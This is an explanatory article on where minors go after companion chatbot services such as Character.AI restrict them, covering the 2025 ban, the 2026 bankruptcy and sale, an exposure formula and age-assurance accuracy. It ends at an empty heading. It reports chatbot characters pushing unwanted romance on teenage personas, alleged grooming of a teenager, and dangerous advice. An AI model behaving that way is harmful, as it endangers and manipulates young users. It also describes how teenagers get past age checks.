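# Where minors go after companion chatbot platforms restrict them

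## Companion chatbots and Character.AI's ban on under-18 chat

A companion chatbot is a chatbot whose main attraction is a persistent character with whom the user carries on a relationship or role-play over days or months. The character may be a friend, a partner, a villain or the narrator of a story. Character.AI, run by the California company Character Technologies, is one of the most popular of these services. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended, back-and-forth conversations with its characters. Governments have begun to write similar limits into law.

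The effect of restricting minors' access to companion chatbots depends on what they do next. Some stay on the platform by passing as adults, and some stop using companion chatbots. Others switch to ChatGPT, a smaller companion app, or role-play software that they set up themselves. Restrictions should therefore be judged by their effect on total exposure, which is the time minors spend with companion chatbots across all services, weighted by the risk of each service. Total exposure could remain the same even if teenagers stopped using Character.AI entirely.

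### Companions and assistants

Companies market companion chatbots as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance and as an answer to loneliness, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are presented as tools for many tasks, from homework to recipes. Both can use the same sort of language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation, but a companion service presents the model as a character with a name, a manner and a past, and offers conversation with that character as its product.

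Far more children use assistants than companions. In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion, and 4% had done so in the past four weeks. Character.AI was the most popular companion, tried by 5% of the children, while 1% had tried Chai, a rival app. Children use the two kinds of product for some of the same purposes, though. Of those who had tried either, 54% had used it for what the regulator classes as companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes advice about physical health (33%) as well as talk about feelings and troubles (22%).

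### How Character.AI works

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Users create the characters, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) puts the number of characters at more than ten million. To make one, a user fills in a name, a description, a definition and a greeting, which the platform gives its language model as instructions for playing the character. The creator can then publish the character for others to chat with. Some characters imitate celebrities or anime figures, while others are therapists or trip planners, and one is a piece of cheese.

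Character.AI lets each user run any number of chats with any number of characters, whereas on Replika, another companion app, a user talks to one companion. Character.AI has also sent emails in the name of new characters to draw people further into its library. Users can write a persona for themselves, so that both sides of the conversation are in role. Many characters are narrators that manage a whole cast, and the user types dialogue in quotation marks and stage directions in italics.

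Blake and colleagues cite company figures for average daily use of 75 minutes in one place and about two hours in another. The service had over 20 million monthly users at the time and about 12 million by October 2026. With averages this high, a small share of a country's teenagers can account for a large number of hours, so the number of users is a poor measure of exposure.

The terms of service set the minimum age at 13, or 16 in Europe. Before the ban the company took users' word for it.

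### What teenagers used it for

Blake and colleagues at the University of Sydney studied teenagers' use of Character.AI in the year before the ban and presented their study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. From July 2024 to March 2025, they observed Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. The server had more than 500,000 members. In the last three months of that period, they collected 4,172 posts from the channel where members introduce themselves and, from the channels for feature requests, feedback and stories about characters, another 148 posts by users who described themselves as under 18.

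The researchers used the introductions mostly for counting. Of the writers, 2,088 gave an age between 13 and 17, which is half of the sample and about three quarters of those who gave an age. Another 700 were adults and 22 were under 13. In the full sample, 35% were women, 27% were coded as non-binary, and 20% were men; the rest did not say. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 15% mentioned their mental health, compared with 12% of adults. Of the under-18s, 59% had made at least one character, though this is probably an undercount because many skipped the question.

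The study's account of motives rests mainly on the 148 posts, which the researchers grouped by theme, revising the groups in fortnightly discussions. Much of what they found was storytelling. Teenagers wrote about theatre troupes, summer camps and laboratory experiments, and one reported a plot about a half-cursed spirit that had grown to three books. They borrowed heavily from games and anime, and changed favourites as their tastes changed. One teenager's favourite character was always from the latest show. Most of this doesn't resemble a lonely child's attachment to a single artificial friend, although the study also includes examples of attachment.

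In a second kind of play, teenagers tested limits by insulting characters to see the response and staging shootings and kidnappings. They complained when a villain behaved morally. One 15-year-old's favourite character was Alice the Bully, which had over 316 million chats and which users enjoyed bullying back.

Some of the play was emotional. Users described "comfort bots" for break-ups, period pain, exam nerves or moving house. A 14-year-old made a trio of fake friends who leave the user out. Others sought out cruel or traumatised characters because they wanted to cry or get rid of anger. The same person could use the chatbots in different ways. One 14-year-old described role-playing with characters, venting to them, and at other times just causing chaos.

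Blake and colleagues group these uses into three intents: restoration (seeking comfort or release), exploration (experimenting creatively), and transformation (working out who one is). They also sort the characters into seven types, including the Soother, which reassures the user, and the Proxy, which stands in for someone the user knows.

Many users also complained in the posts that characters forgot the plot, or that filters blocked story events such as a dragon attacking a village. More seriously, they said characters pushed romance on users who had not asked for it, including those playing a child or a sibling. One user described a foster-father character who kept trying to touch her 16-year-old persona.

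The study contrasts these complaints with press coverage that treats romantic role-play as the main danger. The complaints are good evidence that unwanted advances happened, but much weaker evidence of how many teenagers wanted romantic or sexual chat, because those who did had good reason not to say so on the company's own public server. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts and creators, and nobody could verify users' ages.

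Where minors go next depends partly on what they used the chatbot for. A teenager who wanted reassurance can probably get something like it from a general-purpose assistant. One who wanted to direct anime characters through a sword fight has more reason to look for another role-play service, perhaps one with looser filters, since users already complained about the filters.

In March 2025, members of the server ran a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 respondents, 57% chose 17 and only 6% chose 13, the company's minimum age at the time.

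### The ban

Lawsuits preceded the ban. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that February; she alleged that the platform's chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him, according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several of the cases, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

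On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chat time to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to its statement to Fortune (2025). As a stopgap to identify minors, it judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

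Minors kept their accounts and could still read their old chats and generate images, with safety limits. The company also promised them tools for making videos, stories and streams with characters. The main substitute, Stories, arrived on the day chat ended. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* reports that the player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software write one, and then steers the plot by choosing among branches. The format keeps the characters but removes free conversation with them. Of the uses that Blake and colleagues found, Stories replaces some of the storytelling and very little of the venting.

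Child safety advocates welcomed the announcement, but there were doubts about whether it would work. Within a day, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks and about harms from chatbots more broadly. ParentsTogether, an American advocacy group for families, called the decision an important recognition of the risks but objected that the company had not made clear how it would enforce the ban.

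According to Dataconomy, the number of under-18 users fell noticeably before the ban, after Character.AI introduced reports for parents, filtered characters, limits on romantic dialogue and reminders of time spent. Comparing user numbers from before those measures with numbers after the ban would therefore overstate the ban's effect.

Character.AI was slower to enforce the ban outside the United States. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the age checks would arrive country by country over the next few months, starting with the United States. On the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb found that only American users were encountering the new system, which estimates a user's age from account data and asks for a selfie or an identity document if the user disputes the estimate. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand had seen no prompt.

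eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November 2025 as the date from which under-18s could no longer chat on Character.AI, but reports elsewhere that the company introduced age checks for Australians only in early 2026. In between, a 15-year-old who had entered an adult's birthdate could probably have kept chatting. An undated page on Hwb, a Welsh government site, still describes the ban as something the company is working on, and notes that users can easily enter a false age.

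The delay affected a large part of the audience. Only a third of the Discord sample gave the United States as their country, and 55% of the app's downloads come from developing economies, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it found no buyer. A shutdown would have ended open-ended chat there for everyone, including any minors who had passed as adults.

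The simpler reason, according to the court papers, is that the service cost more to run than it earned. Between January and August 2026 the company spent about $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*. Advertisements and in-app purchases had helped revenue grow, but it reached only about $5.3 million in August, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The long conversations that made the platform popular added to the losses, because every reply uses computing power whether or not the user pays.

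These figures do not isolate the effect of the ban. Losing teenagers' chats would have shrunk the audience for advertisers but also lowered computing costs. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that a companion service cannot survive without minors.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The conditions include effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on training models on chats in ways users had not agreed to.

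The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Ten days later the company chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before. The bid was for $10 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Se un chatbot fallisce, che fine fanno le chat?*, and the contract named no parent company or investors.

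By 20 November the states' coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it filed a formal objection to the sale. The platform held more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Chats in those accounts included talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the sale also covered risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. According to the states, the contract did not oblige the buyer to keep the company's privacy promises or honour deletion requests.

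Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's brand, website, apps and models at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and a venture fund called Octave is backing the buyer, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. In September 2025, Disney had ordered the company to stop using its characters, and by the time of the filing it had hired Anand, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*.

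The company said it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs, which was either a concession or a clarification of its position. It will transfer adults' chat histories so that they can continue where they left off. The promise can protect only users the company knows are minors. Rijo reports that the states had already warned that the company may have recorded children's data as adult data, and a teenager who got past the age check would be recorded as an adult too.

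According to Punto Informatico, the attorneys general also fear that a new owner could weaken or drop the company's restrictions on minors, which they describe as voluntary and incomplete. The company's announcement says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its safety and privacy standards.

As of 5 December 2026, the sale is not final. The Delaware court is scheduled to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close both deals around 31 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, has the right to buy the platform.

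## The argument that restrictions push minors somewhere worse

Critics of age restrictions argue that a teenager who loses access to a large, supervised service will move to a smaller, unsupervised one and end up in more danger. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), published shortly before Character.AI announced its ban, applies this argument to chatbots and warns that age rules could send children to offshore providers or to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. It cites pornography sites as a precedent. After Louisiana and other American states required these sites to check ages, some users hid their location with a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, and others moved to sites that ignored the law.

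The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *Government Has a Choice*, thinks the problem is worse for chatbots than for social media, because the alternatives include models running on a teenager's own laptop and offshore services with no safety staff. Some teenagers may well move to these alternatives. Whether minors as a group end up worse off depends on how many hours of chatbot use move and what they move to.

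### Where the hours go

Each hour that a minor used to spend on the restricted service can end in one of three outcomes: circumvention, displacement or stopping. Circumvention means the minor gets past the age check and keeps chatting there, for example by having an older brother take the selfie. Displacement means the minor moves the chat to another service, for example by rebuilding a favourite character on a smaller app or starting to tell ChatGPT about a break-up every night. Stopping means the minor spends the hour on something other than a companion, such as football, sleep or TikTok. Homework help from ChatGPT doesn't count as displacement, because it isn't companion use.

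One person can do more than one of these. A girl who used to spend two hours a day on Character.AI might now spend twenty minutes on a riskier app, having moved twenty minutes of her use and stopped the other hundred. A survey that asked only whether she still used companions would miss this large reduction, which a survey of her screen time would show. If exposure is measured as time multiplied by risk per minute, hers has fallen unless the new app is at least six times as risky per minute as Character.AI.

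Counting hours also gives heavy users most of the weight. In a group of ten teenagers, nine might chat for ten minutes a day and one for five hours. If the nine stop and the heavy user moves elsewhere, 77% of the hours have moved even though 90% of the users have stopped.

### Four premises and their weak points

For displacement to leave minors worse off overall, four things have to be true:

1. The restriction really excludes minors from the service.
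2. Many of the excluded minors keep using companions elsewhere.
3. The services they move to are riskier than the one they left.
4. The added risk to those who move outweighs the benefit to those who stop.

Minors may stay on a platform despite its restrictions. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) easily got past the age gates on companion apps, although Character.AI still took users' word for their age at the time. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms in December 2025. The share of children with such an account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. One companion user who worked with teenagers said in an interview for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) that teenagers would always find a way.

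Minors getting past age checks is a problem for critics of bans as well as supporters. Geist argues both that Australian teenagers have mostly kept their access and that a chatbot ban would drive teenagers to worse services. Both can happen, to different teenagers, but the more minors get past the checks, the fewer are left to move to worse services.

Minors who get around the restrictions can still end up less protected. A minor who passes as an adult on Character.AI loses the safeguards the company had introduced for under-18s, although nothing changes for a minor who had entered a false birthdate years earlier.

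*Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American family-advocacy group Common Sense Media, responds to the objection that some teenagers beat age checks by pointing out that bouncers still check IDs even though fake ones exist. That is a fair answer to anyone who would scrap the checks for that reason, but it doesn't address how many teenagers get past them.

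Those who do leave may spend the time on something quite different. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to cut down and followed their phone use with a tracking app. They estimated that offline activities took 39% of the time lost by Facebook and 29% of the time lost by Instagram. Only 6% of Facebook's lost time went to Instagram and Snapchat, the apps most like it, while games took more than any other kind of app. The researchers had worked for Meta in an antitrust case in which the company argued that it competes with almost anything that takes up people's time. Their results support that argument, though Meta did not fund the paper.

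*Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2022) reports a broadly similar result from an experiment run without the platforms' involvement. Aridor recruited 410 people, mostly from university pools of research volunteers, and blocked either Instagram or YouTube on their phones for one or two weeks. People without Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps, but their total phone use fell. People without YouTube spent more time on apps they installed during the block, which is how a move to unfamiliar services would begin. The published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), also reports a substantial shift to activities away from screens.

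These experiments are good evidence that lost time need not go to the nearest rival. If companion users behaved the same way, much of their lost time would not go to another companion. But the volunteers were not 14-year-olds attached to a character, and their friends were still on Instagram. Aridor expects a longer shutdown to produce more substitution, because people would change their habits and agree with friends on a new app. A companion user doesn't need friends to move too and can switch in an evening. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how much of companion users' lost time would go to another companion.

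Whether the new services are riskier depends heavily on which service the restriction covers. The teenager in Geist's example has lost ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers employ safety teams and direct suicidal users to help. A teenager banned from Character.AI can still move to ChatGPT, which might lower the risk. Common Sense Media rated companion chatbots, including Character.AI, unacceptable for minors after its testers easily drew out sexual role-play and dangerous advice.

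But Fazlullah and colleagues warn that general-purpose assistants can cause the same relational harms as companions. Users who leave may also choose a new service because it lacks limits. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, reports that Reddit users complained of too little sexual content and suggests that heavy limits on the model's output could send users to less regulated platforms.

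Complaints give only a rough idea of which platforms are more dangerous. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing chatbot companies, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). Her cases concern ChatGPT and Character.AI, and more recent complaints concern smaller platforms. A small app could be very dangerous and still produce few complaints, because few people use it.

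One answer to displacement is to restrict minors' access to the other services too. The day after Character.AI's announcement, NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), a statement by an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, called for the same limits at three larger companies. Wider restrictions would probably reduce the number of hours minors move to other services. But the hours that still moved would go to the offshore and self-run alternatives that worry Geist, so the average displaced hour would be riskier.

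Even if current users move somewhere worse, a ban may prevent other children from starting. A 12-year-old who hears about Character.AI and finds it closed has no attachment to a character and little reason to look for a substitute. This benefit grows each year as existing users turn 18 and younger children take their place, and a study of existing users would not measure it. The objection is strongest where minors usually started with the restricted service. Character.AI's clear lead over Chai in eSafety's Australian survey is consistent with that. The objection fails if new users hear about the smaller apps from friends and start there.

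### The arithmetic

The total can be written as a short formula. Set the risk of an hour on the restricted service, before the restriction, at 1. Let s be the share of earlier hours that stays there, now at relative risk r_s, and let q be the share that stops. For each other service i, let d_i be the share of hours that moves to it and r_i its relative risk. Exposure afterwards, as a multiple of exposure before, is

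s·r_s + Σ d_i·r_i

where Σ means adding up over all the other services. The shares s, q and d_i add up to 1. Stopped hours contribute nothing, so q doesn't appear in the sum.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of minors' hours stay on the restricted platform, 40% stop, and 30% move to other services. The hours that stay have a relative risk of 1.2 because the minors now have adult settings, so they contribute 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 to the total risk. The rest of the total depends on which services receive the hours that move.

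| Relative risk of the new services | From hours that stay | From hours that move | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 2.13 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

In this example, the same restriction, with the same number of minors leaving, raises exposure by 26% if an obscure companion app is three times as risky as Character.AI and lowers it by 19% if the app is one and a half times as risky. Exposure stays the same if the app is (1 − 0.36) ÷ 0.3, or about 2.13, times as risky. Informed people could easily disagree about whether the right figure is one and a half or three.

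The example assumes that each displaced hour becomes one hour on the new app. If the new app is more absorbing and the displaced hours grow by half, the bottom row becomes 0.36 + 0.45 × 1.5, or about 1.04, so exposure rises slightly instead of falling. The example also assumes that the tenth hour of use in a day is no more dangerous than the first, which is doubtful for a harm like dependence. Finally, r_i must be the risk to the minors who move. If they are lonelier or more determined than those who stop, an average across all teenagers will be too low.

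Combining risks into a single number also makes it harder to see how they differ. An assistant might be safer than Character.AI for sexual content but no safer for dependence, and anyone combining the two has to decide how much each matters.

The formula needs a separate term for children who never start, because it compares exposure with its past level, not with what it would have been without the restriction. Suppose that without the restriction, new users would have raised exposure from 1 to 1.5 over a few years. With the restriction, existing users contribute the 1.26 from the worst row, but new users contribute only 0.2. Exposure is then 1.46, which is higher than before the restriction but slightly lower than it would have been without it.

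### Bans, parental controls or a different product

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes blanket bans mainly because of the benefits young people would lose, rather than because of displacement. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that they would lose support at any hour, practice at social skills, patient tutoring, and a place to try out sides of themselves that they hide elsewhere. On this view, some of the hours in q are a loss, and a restriction that cut exposure to zero could still be a mistake. The formula doesn't account for this loss because it counts only risk.

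ITIF offers little evidence for these benefits. It cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried a companion, and most of them saw it as a tool rather than a friend. (eSafety found 8% in Australia, so the two surveys probably define companions very differently.) The survey ITIF cites shows what teenagers use companions for, but not whether companions help them.

ITIF also objects that age checks burden adults and override parents. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (Ambrose, 2026) criticises a US Senate bill for giving parents no way to consent and for treating a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a flag that a parent sets once on a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child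 from that content. Parents would also get time limits and content filters. A device flag would help against displacement because it would still apply when the child moved to another app. But it would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and an offshore site that ignores a ban could ignore the flag too.

Common Sense Media takes the opposite view. Its 2025 assessment recommends that nobody under 18 use social companions, and Fazlullah and colleagues want such products kept from children if companies cannot reliably prevent harmful and manipulative behaviour. They urge legislators to cover as many products and companies as possible while concentrating on the worst risks. Geist treats displacement as a reason not to restrict these products, but under this approach it is a reason to restrict more of them.

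Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) compares bans on companions to product recalls. Under that approach, companies would have to prove their products safe before putting them back on the market, which seems right for products sold to children. An earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), makes the comparison with harmful medical products. The analogy works less well for displacement, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw an app but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

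Jain wants the product changed for everyone. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025), she called the age limit a "good first step" but objected that it kept the features that foster dependence in both adults and children. In a Bloomberg Law interview carried by Bloomberg Government, she said that the ban changes none of the incentives to design the products differently. She has reason to worry about adults because roughly 80% of the people who have contacted her are men, and she describes users whose use reached 10, 12 or even 16 hours a day.

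A safer design also protects minors who have passed as adults, which is a clear advantage over an age limit. If a redesign cut the risk of every hour by a third and nobody left, exposure would fall to 0.67, lower than in any row of the table. But users can leave a safer product too, as *Caught in a Mafia Romance* warns. If a tenth of the hours went to a service three times as risky as the original design, exposure would be 0.9.

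Geist also prefers a duty on companies, with different designs for different ages, provided regulators can enforce it. He thinks this suits chatbots better than social media because a chatbot produces its replies in response to each user's prompts.

Jain also raised a harm that the formula omits, which is the effect of suddenly losing access on teenagers who are attached to a companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent grief or distress. It recommends technical and emotional support for users who leave. This is a strong argument for ending access gradually but a weaker one for keeping it, because attachments deepen while access continues.

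### What would settle the question

To fill in the formula, researchers would need records from the phones and computers of the same minors before and after a restriction. Only linked records can show whether minors moved their chatting from Character.AI to another app or stopped chatting. Researchers would also need a comparison group of similar minors whom the restriction did not affect, because chatbot use was changing anyway. Finally, they would need the minors' ages from a source other than the platform, because a minor who gets past an age check appears in the platform's records as an adult. The company's count of minors in open-ended chat should therefore drop to zero whether minors left or got past the check.

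Character.AI introduced age checks country by country, so researchers already tracking teenagers' devices in the United States and Canada could have compared the two groups during the months when only Americans faced the checks.

The closest real example concerns social media. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of 4,121 Australian children aged 10 to 16, each paired with a parent. Researchers first surveyed them just before the under-16 rule took effect. The study also included optional phone tracking, which records the name of each app and when and for how long the child uses it. Of the 3,036 eligible children, 940 agreed and had their parents' consent, 318 installed the software, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026.

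The study is carefully designed, but its sample is too small to measure companion use. eSafety's separate survey found that 4% had used a companion in the past month, which would be about five of the tracked children. To protect privacy, the tracking also leaves out web addresses, so it would miss a child who used a companion through a browser. The study has no comparison group because the rule covers the whole country, and the eSafety Commissioner accepts that it will be better at showing whether the rule contributed to a change than at proving that the rule caused it. It runs for two years, but some effects may take five to ten. A study of companions would have to recruit heavy users before a restriction began and put tracking software on their computers as well as their phones.

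Downloads, searches and forum posts are much easier to collect, but a download doesn't show the user's age or how often they open the app. A search for an alternative to Character.AI may come from an adult who resents being asked for a selfie to verify their age, and many people who search never switch.

Forum posts can make migration look larger or smaller than it is. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examined Voat, a rival to Reddit, around the time of several Reddit bans. After Reddit closed a community called FatPeopleHate in 2015, activity in the associated Voat community rose from 180 posts and other interactions in 90 days to 46,750. Yet the share that discussed moving between the platforms fell from 3.81% to 0.56%, so that share alone would have suggested that interest in moving was falling while activity rose sharply. Only about a fifth of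 the items flagged by Ahmed's strictest keyword filter were about migration, and the filter missed 87% of the items that were about it. Ahmed did not match accounts across the two sites, so the surge in activity can't establish how many people moved.

It is also hard to tell which posts teenagers wrote. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to judge from the text whether a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written each post, based on stated ages and mentions of parents, teachers and exams. The model missed about a quarter of the posts labelled as teenagers' in a test set, and the researchers never verified the writers' ages. Posts like these are still useful for planning a better study because they show which apps users recommend to one another, and the study should record traffic to those apps.

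## How a platform decides who is a minor

A platform that bans minors has to work out which of its accounts belong to them. Methods for doing this, called age assurance, range from asking for a birthdate to inspecting a passport. Stronger methods require more from adults as well as children, so Character.AI and OpenAI both start with a light check and require more only from users who dispute the result. Any check can miss a minor or flag an adult, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

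### Typed birthdates

The simplest check calculates a user's age from the birth date they type in. It barely intrudes on privacy. Nearly all its errors let minors pass as adults, because a 14-year-old who wants access has good reason to claim to be 18, and few adults claim to be 14. eSafety considers it "flawed and inadequate" as a platform's only check.

Platforms usually relied on users to state their own age. According to the regulator, between July and September 2025 Character.AI, Chai and two smaller companion services, Chub AI and Nomi, had nothing stronger than typed ages and app-store ratings. The ratings added little because Apple's store applied them only on devices with parental controls turned on. Chai took no action even when it found a user below its minimum age. In the regulator's survey, 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used a companion or assistant app meant for adults,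 and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. In February 2026, shortly before new Australian rules took effect, Apple announced tighter checks on downloads of adults-only apps in Australia.

The error from a false birthdate also persists as the child gets older. An 11-year-old who claims to be 16 becomes an adult in the company's records at 13.

### Age inference

Age inference means estimating whether a user is under 18 from account data and behaviour the company already has on record. OpenAI's version uses the age of the account, the hours the user is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the user's stated age, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). PiunikaWeb reports that Character.AI's version uses login information, activity on the platform, signals from third parties and the kinds of character a user chats with.

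These signals are least reliable for users close to 18. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same school year have the same homework and timetable, and probably like the same characters. The software has little data on a new account, and an account shared by a parent and child mixes the signals of both. The software is also likely to underestimate the age of adults with youthful tastes.

To infer which users are minors, a company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, which on a companion service may include talk about sex, grief or self-harm. This can intrude on users' privacy even though they don't have to provide anything extra. Most users will never know how the software classified them unless they lose a feature.

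### Facial age estimation

Facial age estimation uses a photograph or short video of a person's face to estimate their age or whether they have reached a given age. It doesn't identify the person. Face recognition compares two images to see whether they show the same person, whereas age estimation needs only one, which the company can then delete.

The main official test is an ongoing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated August 2025) tested companies' and universities' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the immigration-office photographs, age estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were off by an average of 2.2 years for the most accurate algorithm and 5.9 years for the least accurate.

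An error of two years is too large for a cut-off at exactly 18. Services that use these tools can therefore set a higher "challenge age", such as 25, and require anyone who looks younger to prove their age in another way. The table shows the share of people at each true age whom three of the 33 algorithms judged to be 25 or older. These three had the lowest, middle and highest rates for 17-year-olds, and the figures are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

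| True age | Idemia (lowest) | Ondato (middle) | Hangzhuo AIlu (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

The choice of supplier matters a great deal. About one 17-year-old in 50 would pass as an adult with Idemia's algorithm, compared with about half with Hangzhuo AIlu's. Newer algorithms have improved on some of these results. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's May 2026 update, at 1.7%. Dermalog's two entries in the August 2025 results had been well behind the leaders.

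Idemia's algorithm keeps out 98% of 17-year-olds, but it also turns away 97% of 18-year-olds and about 90% of 20-year-olds, who then have to prove their age another way. Hanaoka and colleagues report that it turns away 14% of adults overall, but that average gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. A companion service with a young audience would send a much larger share of its adults to a second check.

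Errors also differ by sex and place of birth. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through a larger share of girls than boys. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British supplier, let through 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls. An Innovatrics algorithm let through 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. A single average error rate could understate how many minors get through on a service like Character.AI, where women outnumbered men in the Discord sample and most downloads come from developing economies.

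Some people look consistently older than they are. NIST also tested the algorithms on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself almost every day for years. The first six algorithms it examined overestimated his age, typically by about five years. A 17-year-old whose age was overestimated by five years would be estimated at 22, which passes a threshold of 18 or 21 but fails one of 25. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimates varied considerably from frame to frame even while he was almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

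Ages are probably harder to estimate from real selfies than from most of NIST's photographs. The algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office portraits, and the test leaves out disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the software. The August 2025 results also don't include an algorithm from Persona, the company that checks ages for Character.AI and OpenAI, so they don't show Persona's error rate.

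How private a selfie check is depends on where the software runs. On Discord, age is estimated on the user's own device and the company receives only an age group, according to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. When Persona checks ChatGPT users, it receives the selfie and deletes it within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

### Identity documents

A document check reads a date of birth from an image of a passport, driving licence or similar ID. Some checks also compare the photograph on the ID with a live selfie to confirm that it belongs to the person presenting it. In Italy, Persona may ask ChatGPT users for both a document and a selfie.

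Checking an identity document is the only one of the four methods that can reliably tell someone who turns 18 tomorrow from someone who turned 18 yesterday. It can still fail if the document is forged or belongs to someone else. It also shuts out adults who have no suitable document or refuse to show one, and the company can't easily distinguish them from minors who abandoned the check.

Checking ID is the most intrusive method because it ties a legal identity to an account that the user may have meant to keep anonymous. Platforms reduce the risk by having an outside firm do the check. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona but never the ID, and Character.AI likewise says it has no access to users' documents. In both cases, Persona keeps the documents for a week. The user still has to trust Persona during that week, and has to trust that nobody will connect Persona's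 records to the platform's.

### Character.AI's sequence

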